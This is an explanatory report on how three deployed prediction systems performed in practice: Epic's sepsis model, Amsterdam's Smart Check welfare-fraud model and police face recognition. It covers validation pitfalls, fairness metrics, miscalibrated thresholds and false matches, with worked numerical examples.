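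Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested Epic's model on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. For each of three cut-off points, they took the patient's highest score up to then. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they treated as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

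| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did little better than guessing before clinicians acted. Counting only the scores from before a blood culture was ordered lowered its AUROC to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, and no other single order made as large a difference. Doctors tend to order a culture when they strongly suspect an infection.

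Leakage explains only part of the drop, because the record also holds less information earlier in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when predicting earlier. If the added difficulty also accounts for 0.09 of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost, leakage explains the other 0.06.

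The counting method may also have lowered the last figure, an AUROC of 0.47. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria five hours after admission, whereas patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours, so many of those without sepsis had far more chances to record a single high score. That could explain why the AUROC was slightly below 0.5, and it is a reason not to read the result as evidence that the model ranked patients backwards.

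The alert also often came late at two emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits there in 2023. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Within a six-hour window, the sensitivity was 14.7% and the positive predictive value was 7.6%. The alert appeared only when somebody opened the patient's chart, so the way the hospitals displayed it may explain part of the delay.

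### Alerts during the pandemic

In spring 2020, American hospitals cancelled elective surgery and filled with COVID-19 patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case, using a threshold of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day. From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

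This is a distribution shift. Part of the shift arises because people recovering from planned operations are seldom very ill, so sending them home raises the share of patients who trigger alerts. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered one, the original 953 alerts would have come to 14% of those who remained. The actual figure was 21%, rising to 23% two weeks later, because the new patients were sicker.

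The study did not test whether the alerts had become less accurate. Many may have been correct in that the patient was deteriorating. But hospitals had designed their responses to the alert for bacterial sepsis, and those responses don't necessarily suit a viral disease.

Nurses at the University of Michigan reported more alerts than they could handle, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Alert counts later confirmed that the number had been rising at that time. Larger hospitals generally had a similar rise, while smaller ones varied. Singh told Piatek that the study did not measure alert fatigue, so the nurses' reports remain the main evidence of the burden.

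### Version 2

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company changed its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, an international standard. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes company documents saying that the new version also relies less on antibiotic orders and that Epic recommends training it on each hospital's own data before use. The new model combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, while the old model used a single weighted sum.

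Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems that had trained version 2 on local data. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
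|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site. The researchers ran version 1 silently on the same patients, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, with a PPV of 7% to 14%. Version 2's AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. Version 1 had failed this test at Michigan, so the result suggests that Epic largely repaired the leakage.

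The same score means different things at different hospitals. Michigan would catch well under 60% of its sepsis cases at Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would face many more false alarms at Michigan's threshold of 14. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

False alarms remain the main practical problem. Staff who responded to every high score would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The model is also of limited use at the start of a visit, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. The study therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

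Doctors' decisions still affect the labels, even if they now matter less as inputs. The study's version of Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics as evidence that somebody suspected an infection, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised does not count as a case. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that turn a deteriorating patient into a recorded case, so that the alert is counted as correct. Sepsis rates did not rise after the hospitals introduced version 2, which counts against a large effect of this kind. However, all four hospitals were already using version 1's alerts, so the comparison cannot reveal any effect that began earlier.

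### Counting patients or counting predictions

A model that produces a new score every 15 minutes may generate hundreds of predictions for one patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) showed that the model's measured performance depends heavily on how evaluators handle those predictions. The researchers collected version 2's scores for 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system in Massachusetts. Staff could not see the scores, so no alert influenced treatment. The AUROC was 0.86 at the patient level and 0.62 at the prediction level. It fell to 0.53 when the researchers also simulated muting, in which an alert silences further alerts for eight hours.

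The per-patient method gives each patient one score, which is the highest from the eight hours before onset if they develop sepsis and the highest from the whole stay if they don't. The per-prediction method calculates an AUROC for each hour of the stay, using every patient's highest score from the past two hours to predict whether sepsis follows in the next eight. It then averages these AUROCs, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

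Suppose, in an invented example, that 12 patients arrive together and a model scores them at three times.

| Patient | Hour 2 | Hour 10 | Hour 20 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | – | – | Sepsis at hour 6 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 20 | Sepsis at hour 24 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 | No sepsis |
| Nine others | 5 | – | – | Home before hour 10 |

In the per-patient calculation, A's score is 40 and B's is 20, because B's earlier scores of 50 came too soon to count. Pairing each of these two with each of the ten patients who never had sepsis makes 20 pairs. The model ranks 19 correctly, all except the pair of B and C, so the AUROC is 0.95.

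Counting predictions means comparing patients' scores at each hour. At hour 2, only A is within eight hours of sepsis. A's score is higher than those of C and the nine others but lower than B's, so 10 of 11 pairs are correct, or 0.91. At hour 10, nobody is within eight hours of sepsis, so there are no pairs to compare. At hour 20, the only pair is B and C, and the model ranks them in the wrong order, which scores zero. The average, weighted by the 12 patients at hour 2 and the two at hour 20, is 0.78.

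The scores are the same, but the per-patient method ignored B's early alarms and compared B with nine healthy people who had gone home long before B fell ill. Both effects were possible in the Tufts data, where the median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for patients with it. The researchers add that a short stay leaves little time for a false alarm. At a threshold of 25, they found about six false alerts for each true one when counting patients and 24 when counting predictions.

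Muting can make matters worse because early false alarms are common among patients who later develop sepsis. If an alert fires at hour 0 and sepsis begins at hour 10, the alert is two hours too early to count as correct. It then mutes the model until hour 8, which covers most of the period when an alert would have counted. Hospitals use muting to reduce alert fatigue, and Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend it for version 2. In their simulation, muting greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most remaining alerts were still false.

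A doctor might still want a warning ten hours ahead. The per-prediction method counts that warning as an error because it falls outside the window the evaluator chose, and a longer window would give a different AUROC. Tuttle and colleagues accept that neither method establishes how useful the model is. They also found a larger gap than others have. In the four-system study, the per-prediction AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours. Those hospitals had trained the model on their own patients, while Tufts tested the general version, which may explain some of the difference.

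### What the alerts did for patients

Whether a sepsis alert helps patients depends on how staff respond to it as well as on the model's accuracy. MetroHealth tested the effect of the alerts in practice with a randomised trial of version 1 in its emergency department in 2019. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports on 598 patients. For 285 of them, when the model predicted sepsis, the record displayed a flag and the department's pharmacist received a notice. The other 313 received standard care.

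Patients in the alert group got antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. Over 28 days, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Antibiotic and fluid use did not increase, which is evidence against the worry that false alarms would lead to overtreatment.

The trial does not establish that these patients had shorter stays or "lived longer", as Epic's nursing director told Siwicki they did. Hospital Healthcare reports that the differences in length of stay and hospital deaths were not statistically significant. The hospital also ended the trial early, and trials that stop early on good results tend to overstate the benefit. Since the pharmacist's notice was part of the intervention, the gain may be due as much to how the hospital organised its response as to the model.

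Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, told Contagion that a validation tests how well the model does, whereas a trial tests whether a doctor does better with it (*Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*). The two kinds of result are compatible because an alert that finds a few patients sooner can shorten the average wait for antibiotics while still missing most cases.

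Cull and colleagues compared death rates before and after their hospital turned the alerts on. Among patients who scored at least 5 and had not yet received suitable antibiotics, deaths fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. Other changes in care over the same period could have contributed, and the researchers call their study "hypothesis generating". Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and others that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. The evidence for a benefit from version 1 therefore comes mainly from one trial at one hospital.

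The evidence for sepsis alerts in general is stronger. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of various systems and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert than without. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* describes a similar reduction for TREWS, a system associated with Johns Hopkins University, among patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours. That comparison was not randomized, and patients whose sepsis is easy to confirm may differ from the rest.

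A sepsis algorithm can still perform well at a new hospital. Duke University's Sepsis Watch kept its strong accuracy when researchers tested it at another health system. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis research, notes that such results remain uncommon.

The validations of Epic's model measured missed cases, late warnings and the number of alerts, but none of these studies measured harm to patients. A patient whose case is missed is worse off than without the tool only if staff were reassured by the lack of an alert, if false alarms drew them away, or if the hospital gave up a better way of detecting sepsis. Researchers have suggested that the first two may happen but haven't shown how often. On the third, Epic's own analysis found that version 1 identified about 10% more septic patients than an older rule based on vital signs and white blood cell counts, and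 raised alerts on 27% fewer patients.

Harm could also go unnoticed. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* notes that nobody is required to report to a central body when faulty AI leads to inappropriate care. The four-system study of version 2 did not examine deaths or other outcomes, so its better accuracy has not yet been shown to save lives. As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

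## Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applications

A false alarm about welfare fraud can take away a family's income. In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced an algorithm that scored childcare benefit claims for the risk of error or fraud, and it gave higher scores to people without Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* describes how the authorities suspended the benefits of parents the algorithm selected and investigated them under harsh rules. Officials had to review each flagged claim but weren't told why its score was high. Parents fell into debt, lost their homes or divorced. The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the whole government resigned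 in 2021. It remains unclear how much of this was due to the algorithm, because the authorities also selected parents in other ways.

Rotterdam used a risk score from 2017 to 2021 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate, about 1,000 of them each year. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Some recipients only had to send in documents, but investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to reduced benefits, large repayment demands or the loss of all support. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the model and ran it on the city's training data. The model flagged mothers with money problems almost three times as often as men with the opposite characteristics. The journalists did not know who had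 broken the rules, so they could not compare error rates between groups. The city suspended the score after its own tests found bias it could not remove.

### How Smart Check worked

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019 and set out to avoid these mistakes. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said the city wanted to check only the people who really needed checking. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city also hoped to protect applicants, because anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

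Normally, a caseworker reads each new application and sends any that look wrong to the enforcement department. Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening. It used 15 features, such as whether applicants had received benefits before, the value of their assets and the number of addresses they had on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnic background.

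The model was an *explainable boosting machine*, which learns a separate curve for how risk changes with each feature's value and adds the features' contributions to get a score. Staff can therefore see how much each feature raised or lowered an applicant's score, which is difficult with most machine-learning models. Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using their outcomes to label each case as worth investigating or not. The city admitted that these labels were open to interpretation. They were also selective labels, because the records covered only people someone had already chosen to investigate.

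*Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the model in the Algorithm Register, sets out three steps that followed a flag. An enforcement officer checked whether the application needed investigating, a colleague carried out the investigation, and an employee of another department decided on the application. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, sometimes unannounced. An investigation could also delay an applicant's money. By Bodaar's figures, more than half of such investigations found no wrongdoing.

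### Four measures of fairness

The city wanted the model to work equally well for different groups, so it had to decide how to measure "equally well". Lighthouse Reports later tested Smart Check with the city's help and published results for the original version. The table converts the published percentages into counts for 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
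| Flagged, worth investigating | 209 | 353 |
| Flagged, not worth investigating | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, worth investigating | 261 | 244 |
| Not flagged, not worth investigating | 393 | 226 |

*Statistical parity* requires the model to flag the same share of each group. The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged people who were not worth investigating, so it equals 1 minus the PPV. The *false positive share* is the proportion of the whole group that was wrongly flagged, while the false positive rate is the proportion of those not worth investigating who were flagged.

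| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 346 / 1,000 = 35% | 530 / 1,000 = 53% |
| False discovery rate | 137 / 346 = 40% | 177 / 530 = 33% |
| False positive share | 137 / 1,000 = 14% | 177 / 1,000 = 18% |
| False positive rate | 137 / 530 = 26% | 177 / 403 = 44% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures. It disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong.

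The measures give different results because the groups' base rates differ. In these data, 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating. A group's false positive share is f·(1 − b), where f is its false positive rate and b is its base rate. Two groups with different base rates can therefore have the same false positive rate or the same false positive share, but not both, unless the model wrongly flags nobody.

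If the model had made errors at the same rates for non-Dutch applicants as it did for Dutch applicants, catching 44% of the people worth investigating and wrongly flagging 26% of the others, three other measures would still have differed between the groups. The model would have flagged 37% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate would have been 28% for non-Dutch applicants and 40% for Dutch applicants, and the false positive share would have been 10% and 14%, respectively.

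Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, the proportion of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged. The city reasoned that an investigation without good cause is a burden, and that each group should bear the same amount of it. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure focused too much on the model's efficiency. But under the city's choice, people with nothing wrong in their applications could still run a greater risk of being flagged if they were not Dutch. If the model had wrongly flagged 137 of every 1,000 people in both groups, the false positive rate would have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants.

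Reducing bias by one definition need not increase it by another, although Lighthouse Reports writes that it always will. A perfect model would flag 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants, all of them correctly, which would narrow the gap on all four measures. The trade-off arises when developers move errors from one group to another without reducing their number. These base rates are also uncertain because they come from officials' judgements. If officials judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, part of the difference between 47% and 60% would be due to their bias.

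### The first test and the reweighting

Before letting the model affect anyone, the city ran it on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Specialists re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

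The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, the opposite of the model's pattern, but they were less biased than the model overall.

The developers tried to correct the model's nationality bias with *reweighting*, which makes some training cases count more than others. They gave more weight to Western applicants who were worth investigating and to non-Western applicants who were not, and less to the rest.

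In an invented example, 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the old records were worth investigating. The developers give a weight of 1.25 to the 40 Western applicants who were worth investigating and to the 40 non-Western applicants who were not. Everyone else gets a weight of 0.83. Each group now counts as 50 people worth investigating and 50 who are not. If a feature, such as having several past addresses, helped to predict who was worth investigating only because it was more common among non-Western applicants, it no longer does. The model can still use the feature if it also helps to predict who is worth investigating within each group.

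The method worked on stored data, where Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed a closer look. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the team could continue because the model was now fair.

However, the correction considerably widened the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened that gap too. The city had not looked at parents in its bias analysis. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that balancing the results for migrants as a whole would not guarantee fairness for smaller groups, such as migrant women.

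### The live pilot

In a 2023 pilot, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the Algorithm Register lists April to July.

The bias had reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children.

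The model also failed at its main task. The city had wanted fewer investigations and a larger share that found something wrong. Instead, the number of investigations rose, and the share that found something was about the same as when caseworkers chose the cases. Accounts differ on how the city made this comparison. The Pulitzer Center reports that a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, making a direct comparison impossible. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison relied on earlier figures, and changes in who applied could have affected the result.

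In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot was over. The harm to applicants was probably limited, since the pilot was short and several people reviewed a case before anyone lost money. But more people had to go through an investigation, including some who had done nothing wrong.

### A threshold from the wrong population

The extra investigations likely happened because the developers took a threshold of 0.56 from the training cases and applied it to a population with a much lower base rate. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants.

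For Dutch applicants, the model's sensitivity was about 44% and its false positive rate about 26%. To give an idea of the effect, the table applies these rates to 1,000 applicants at the base rate in the test and at 7%.

| | Base rate 47% | Base rate 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 209 | 31 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 241 |
| Total flagged | 346 | 272 |
| PPV | 60% | 11% |

At the lower base rate, the positive predictive value falls from about 60% to about 11%, and the model flags 272 people, whereas caseworkers would have flagged about 70.

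The 7% is an assumption about the share that truly needed investigating. It is the share that caseworkers flagged, and they flagged some people without good reason and missed others. The Participation Council, a committee that represents welfare recipients in Amsterdam, put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%, which would lower the PPV to 5%. If the true share was 20%, the PPV would be 30%.

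The 2023 pilot suggests that 11% is too low. Just under half of the investigations that caseworkers started found something wrong, and the model reportedly did about as well. If so, either far more than 7% of applications had problems, or the reweighted model wrongly flagged a smaller share of people than the original did.

Developers can estimate how far a threshold needs to move. Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating and the scores were well calibrated for them, so that a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance. The odds were then 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27. In the training data, the odds for an average case were 1, and with a base rate of 7% they are 0.07 to 0.93, or about 0.075. If the features separate the two kinds of applicant as well as before, the odds for every score shrink by the same factor:

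1.27 × 0.075 ≈ 0.096.

That means an application that just crossed the threshold would have had about a 9% chance of being worth investigating, not 56%. For the threshold to correspond to a 56% chance again, the city would have had to raise it to about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports considers this an easy fix for the excess flags. But with a higher threshold, the model would also have missed more of the faulty applications, and the original model was already missing more than half of those from Dutch applicants.

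Rotterdam's training data had the same defect. According to Lighthouse Reports, about half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample of the city's welfare recipients. The scores were therefore too high, but this did not increase the number of investigations, because Rotterdam ranked people by score and investigated only those at the top.

Amsterdam could also have gotten a better estimate by fully investigating several hundred applications chosen at random. Officials would have learned how many really had problems and how many of those the model missed. *Random Sample as a Pre-pilot Evaluation of Benefits and Risks*, by Vethman, Schaaphok and colleagues, proposes this kind of test for public bodies before they begin a pilot. Such a test would put some blameless people through an investigation, but the city could limit the burden by attaching no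 consequences to it, as it did in the first test.

### Why the bias reversed

A threshold that is too low raises the number of wrong flags, but there is no obvious reason for it to reverse the model's bias, so that Dutch applicants and women are wrongly flagged more often. Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the model's results from before and after reweighting, found this reversal harder to explain than the excess flags.

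Chance may have played a part, since 1,600 applications are not many once they are divided into groups. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. That would be 80 men and 98 women, or about 22% more women. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six. If the rates were 20% and 24.4% instead, it would appear only about one time in thirty. Lighthouse Reports compared people by eight characteristics, which made it more likely that at least one comparison would show a large gap by chance. However, Lighthouse Reports describes the gap between Dutch and immigrant applicants as substantial, and a large gap is harder to attribute to chance.

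The reweighting may also have overcorrected. It offset the difference between Western and non-Western applicants in the old investigations, which officials had not selected at random. If the difference was smaller among new applicants, the same correction would have made errors more common for Dutch applicants than for non-Dutch applicants. This could explain the reversal by nationality, but it would not directly explain the reversal by sex, because the developers had not tried to correct for sex.

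Neither of two possible explanations for the model's bias has strong evidence. The model may have learned the caseworkers' habits, since they also wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals, but the original model learned from the same records and had the opposite bias. The people applying in 2023 may also have differed from earlier applicants in ways that the 15 features did not capture.

### Whether the city should have continued

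Groot Wassink said it would have been very hard to justify a model whose pilot had shown "enormous bias". De Koning and others on the team wanted about one more year to test and improve it. In 2025, Bodaar said the city would not use AI to assess welfare applications again, and thought it might have been a mistake to start with such a complicated system.

The city's publications give a more favourable picture. Its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the pilot's results as positive by the chosen measures and attributes the decision to stop to the council's concerns. This is hard to reconcile with Groot Wassink's explanation or the figures the city gave Lighthouse Reports. The model's entry in the Algorithm Register, which the city last changed in September 2025, still lists fairer treatment of almost all groups and fewer unnecessary investigations among the model's advantages,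 based on the tests before the pilot.

Many welfare recipients had opposed the project from the beginning. The Participation Council first heard about it in the autumn of 2021 and persuaded the developers to drop several variables, including age. After six months, the council ended its involvement and asked the city to stop the project, calling the experiment "disproportionate" given how few applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, was not surprised by the outcome. She agreed that the caseworkers discriminated too, and said the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living and the distrust that recipients face.

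Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, saw a problem with the decision to stop the pilot, because the city went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The objection is reasonable, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff. But the pilot gave little reason to prefer the model, which had a similar bias to the caseworkers', found problems at about the same rate and led to more investigations.

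De Zwart's objection would apply even to an accurate model. He doubts that a government should be allowed to judge what people will do from data about past behaviour. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Its errors would do less harm, since people flagged wrongly would receive an offer of help they did not need. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews public algorithms, would allow risk profiling of welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions and without characteristics such as gender.

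The project cost the city an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for staff to contact residents in person.

### Welfare algorithms elsewhere in Europe

Few agencies have tested their models as thoroughly as Amsterdam did. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its risk model for bias. By 2025 campaigners were taking the agency to court, claiming that the model discriminates against people with disabilities or low incomes.

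*Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes several other systems that courts and researchers have examined. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful because it breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Austria's employment service developed an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three tiers using variables that included gender and care obligations. In Germany, researchers tested similar models on the employment service's records, but the service did not deploy the models.

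Disputes over risk profiling have continued in the Netherlands. *Profiled Without Protection* (Amnesty International, 2024) describes discrimination in a system for detecting fraud among students. In 2025 a member of the lower house of parliament questioned the government about reports that public bodies may profile people without a specific law permitting it (Tweede Kamer, 2025). The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) asked ten municipalities to release every impact assessment and bias analysis of their algorithms. It warned that outdated records are a danger in themselves. If a city has not recorded that someone's savings are gone, an algorithm may wrongly classify that person as ineligible for welfare.

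There is still little evidence on how such systems behave in use. *Applied and Filtered* reports an independent audit of a public employment system, based on five years of real decisions. The audit measures disparities between groups at each stage of recruitment and over time, so it can reveal changes that a single test before launch would miss.

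## Face recognition and wrongful arrests

Police use face recognition to identify people in photographs, often frames from a shop's or bank's security camera. The best algorithms rarely fail on good photographs. As with Amsterdam's welfare model, a match is only supposed to start an investigation, and police rules commonly require officers to confirm it. Yet officers in several American states have jailed people on little more than a false match.

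### How a police search works

An investigator starts with a *probe image*, such as a still from a video. The software finds the face and uses a neural network to turn it into a *template*, a list of numbers. Templates from photographs of the same person should be more alike than templates from photographs of different people. The software compares the probe's template with those in a *gallery*, a database of known people that may contain mugshots or driver's licence photographs. It gives each comparison a similarity score and ranks the people in the gallery by score.

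*Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests these algorithms, describes two ways to use a system's ranking of possible matches. The system can return only candidates who score above a threshold, which may mean returning nobody. Or it can return a fixed number of candidates, say the top eight, however low they score. Police searches have traditionally used a fixed number. If the person in the photo being searched is not in the database, every candidate on that list is wrong.

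Investigators can also lower the threshold. In an example from *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk about NIST's tests, a search at a threshold of 45 returns nobody and a second search at 42 returns two leads. Each developer chooses its own scale for the scores, and NIST warns against reading them as probabilities, so a "93 percent match" does not mean a 93% chance that the two photographs show the same person.

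A passport check is an easier task for face recognition software than a police search. At a passport check, the software compares a traveller's face with one photograph and checks whether the similarity score is high enough, so an impostor has one chance to match by accident. A police search compares a face with every photograph in the gallery, and each comparison could produce a false match.

### One face against ten million

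The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. Apple claims a rate of about one in a million for unlocking a phone with Face ID. If a police system had the same rate, f, and searched a gallery of N people that did not include the person in the probe image, it would return N·f false matches on average. The chance of at least one false match would be 1 − (1 − f)^N.

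| Faces in the gallery | Average number of false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a passport check) | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

A search of ten million faces returns about ten people, none of them the right one. Because the software rates these ten as most similar to the person in the probe image, an officer who glances at the photographs may well find the match convincing.

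The calculation assumes that the software makes N separate comparisons and that their errors are independent. NIST notes that some algorithms work differently, for example by adjusting scores to the gallery, and their false matches need not increase with the gallery's size. A stricter threshold that lowered the false match rate to one in a billion would also reduce the chance of any false match among ten million faces to 1%, but the system would then miss more of the people who are in the gallery.

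Even a nearly perfect algorithm gives wrong leads if it always returns a candidate. Suppose police run 100 searches, the culprit is in the gallery in 60 of them, and the software ranks the culprit first in 59 of those. It has found 98% of the people it could have found, but 41 of the 100 top candidates are innocent. Police seldom know in advance whether the culprit is in the gallery, so they cannot tell which searches put an innocent person first.

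### Accuracy in NIST's tests

In a 2023 test, an Idemia algorithm found the right person in 99.88% of searches of a gallery of 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a developer's summary of NIST results, lists the same miss rate, 0.12%, for the best algorithm at a threshold where 0.3% of searches for people not in the gallery wrongly returned a match. That is about one false match per four billion comparisons. Klare (2025) found in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* that accuracy on mugshots had hardly changed in three years, while errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs had fallen by about a third.

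These figures come from searches that compared one mugshot with others. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes the low error rates to cooperative subjects, whom an attendant photographs at close range. A thief on a shop's camera may be far away, badly lit and looking down, conditions that these tests didn't cover.

Newer algorithms tolerate much more variation between photographs of the same person than older ones. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with photographs of 12 million other people, and ten algorithms ranked it first when they searched with later photographs of him, including one in full profile. According to Grother, a recent leading algorithm will always find a person who is in the gallery if the photograph on file is not too old and the probe image is unaltered and of reasonable quality, but this does not apply to searches for people who are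 not in the gallery.

Poor images make face recognition software miss matches, and very small ones can also cause false matches. In one of Grother's examples, a 32-by-24-pixel image scored as highly similar to a photograph of someone else. How blur or poor lighting affects false matches depends on the algorithm, and NIST has not yet fully measured it.

False match rates also vary between demographic groups, even with well-lit portraits. NIST set one algorithm to a nominal false match rate of 1 in 33,000 and compared people of the same sex, country of birth and age group. The algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. In general, false matches are more common for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the very young and the old. The differences depend heavily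 on the algorithm. In searches of one photo database, an algorithm returned false matches for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women, partly because the database contained more East Asian women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

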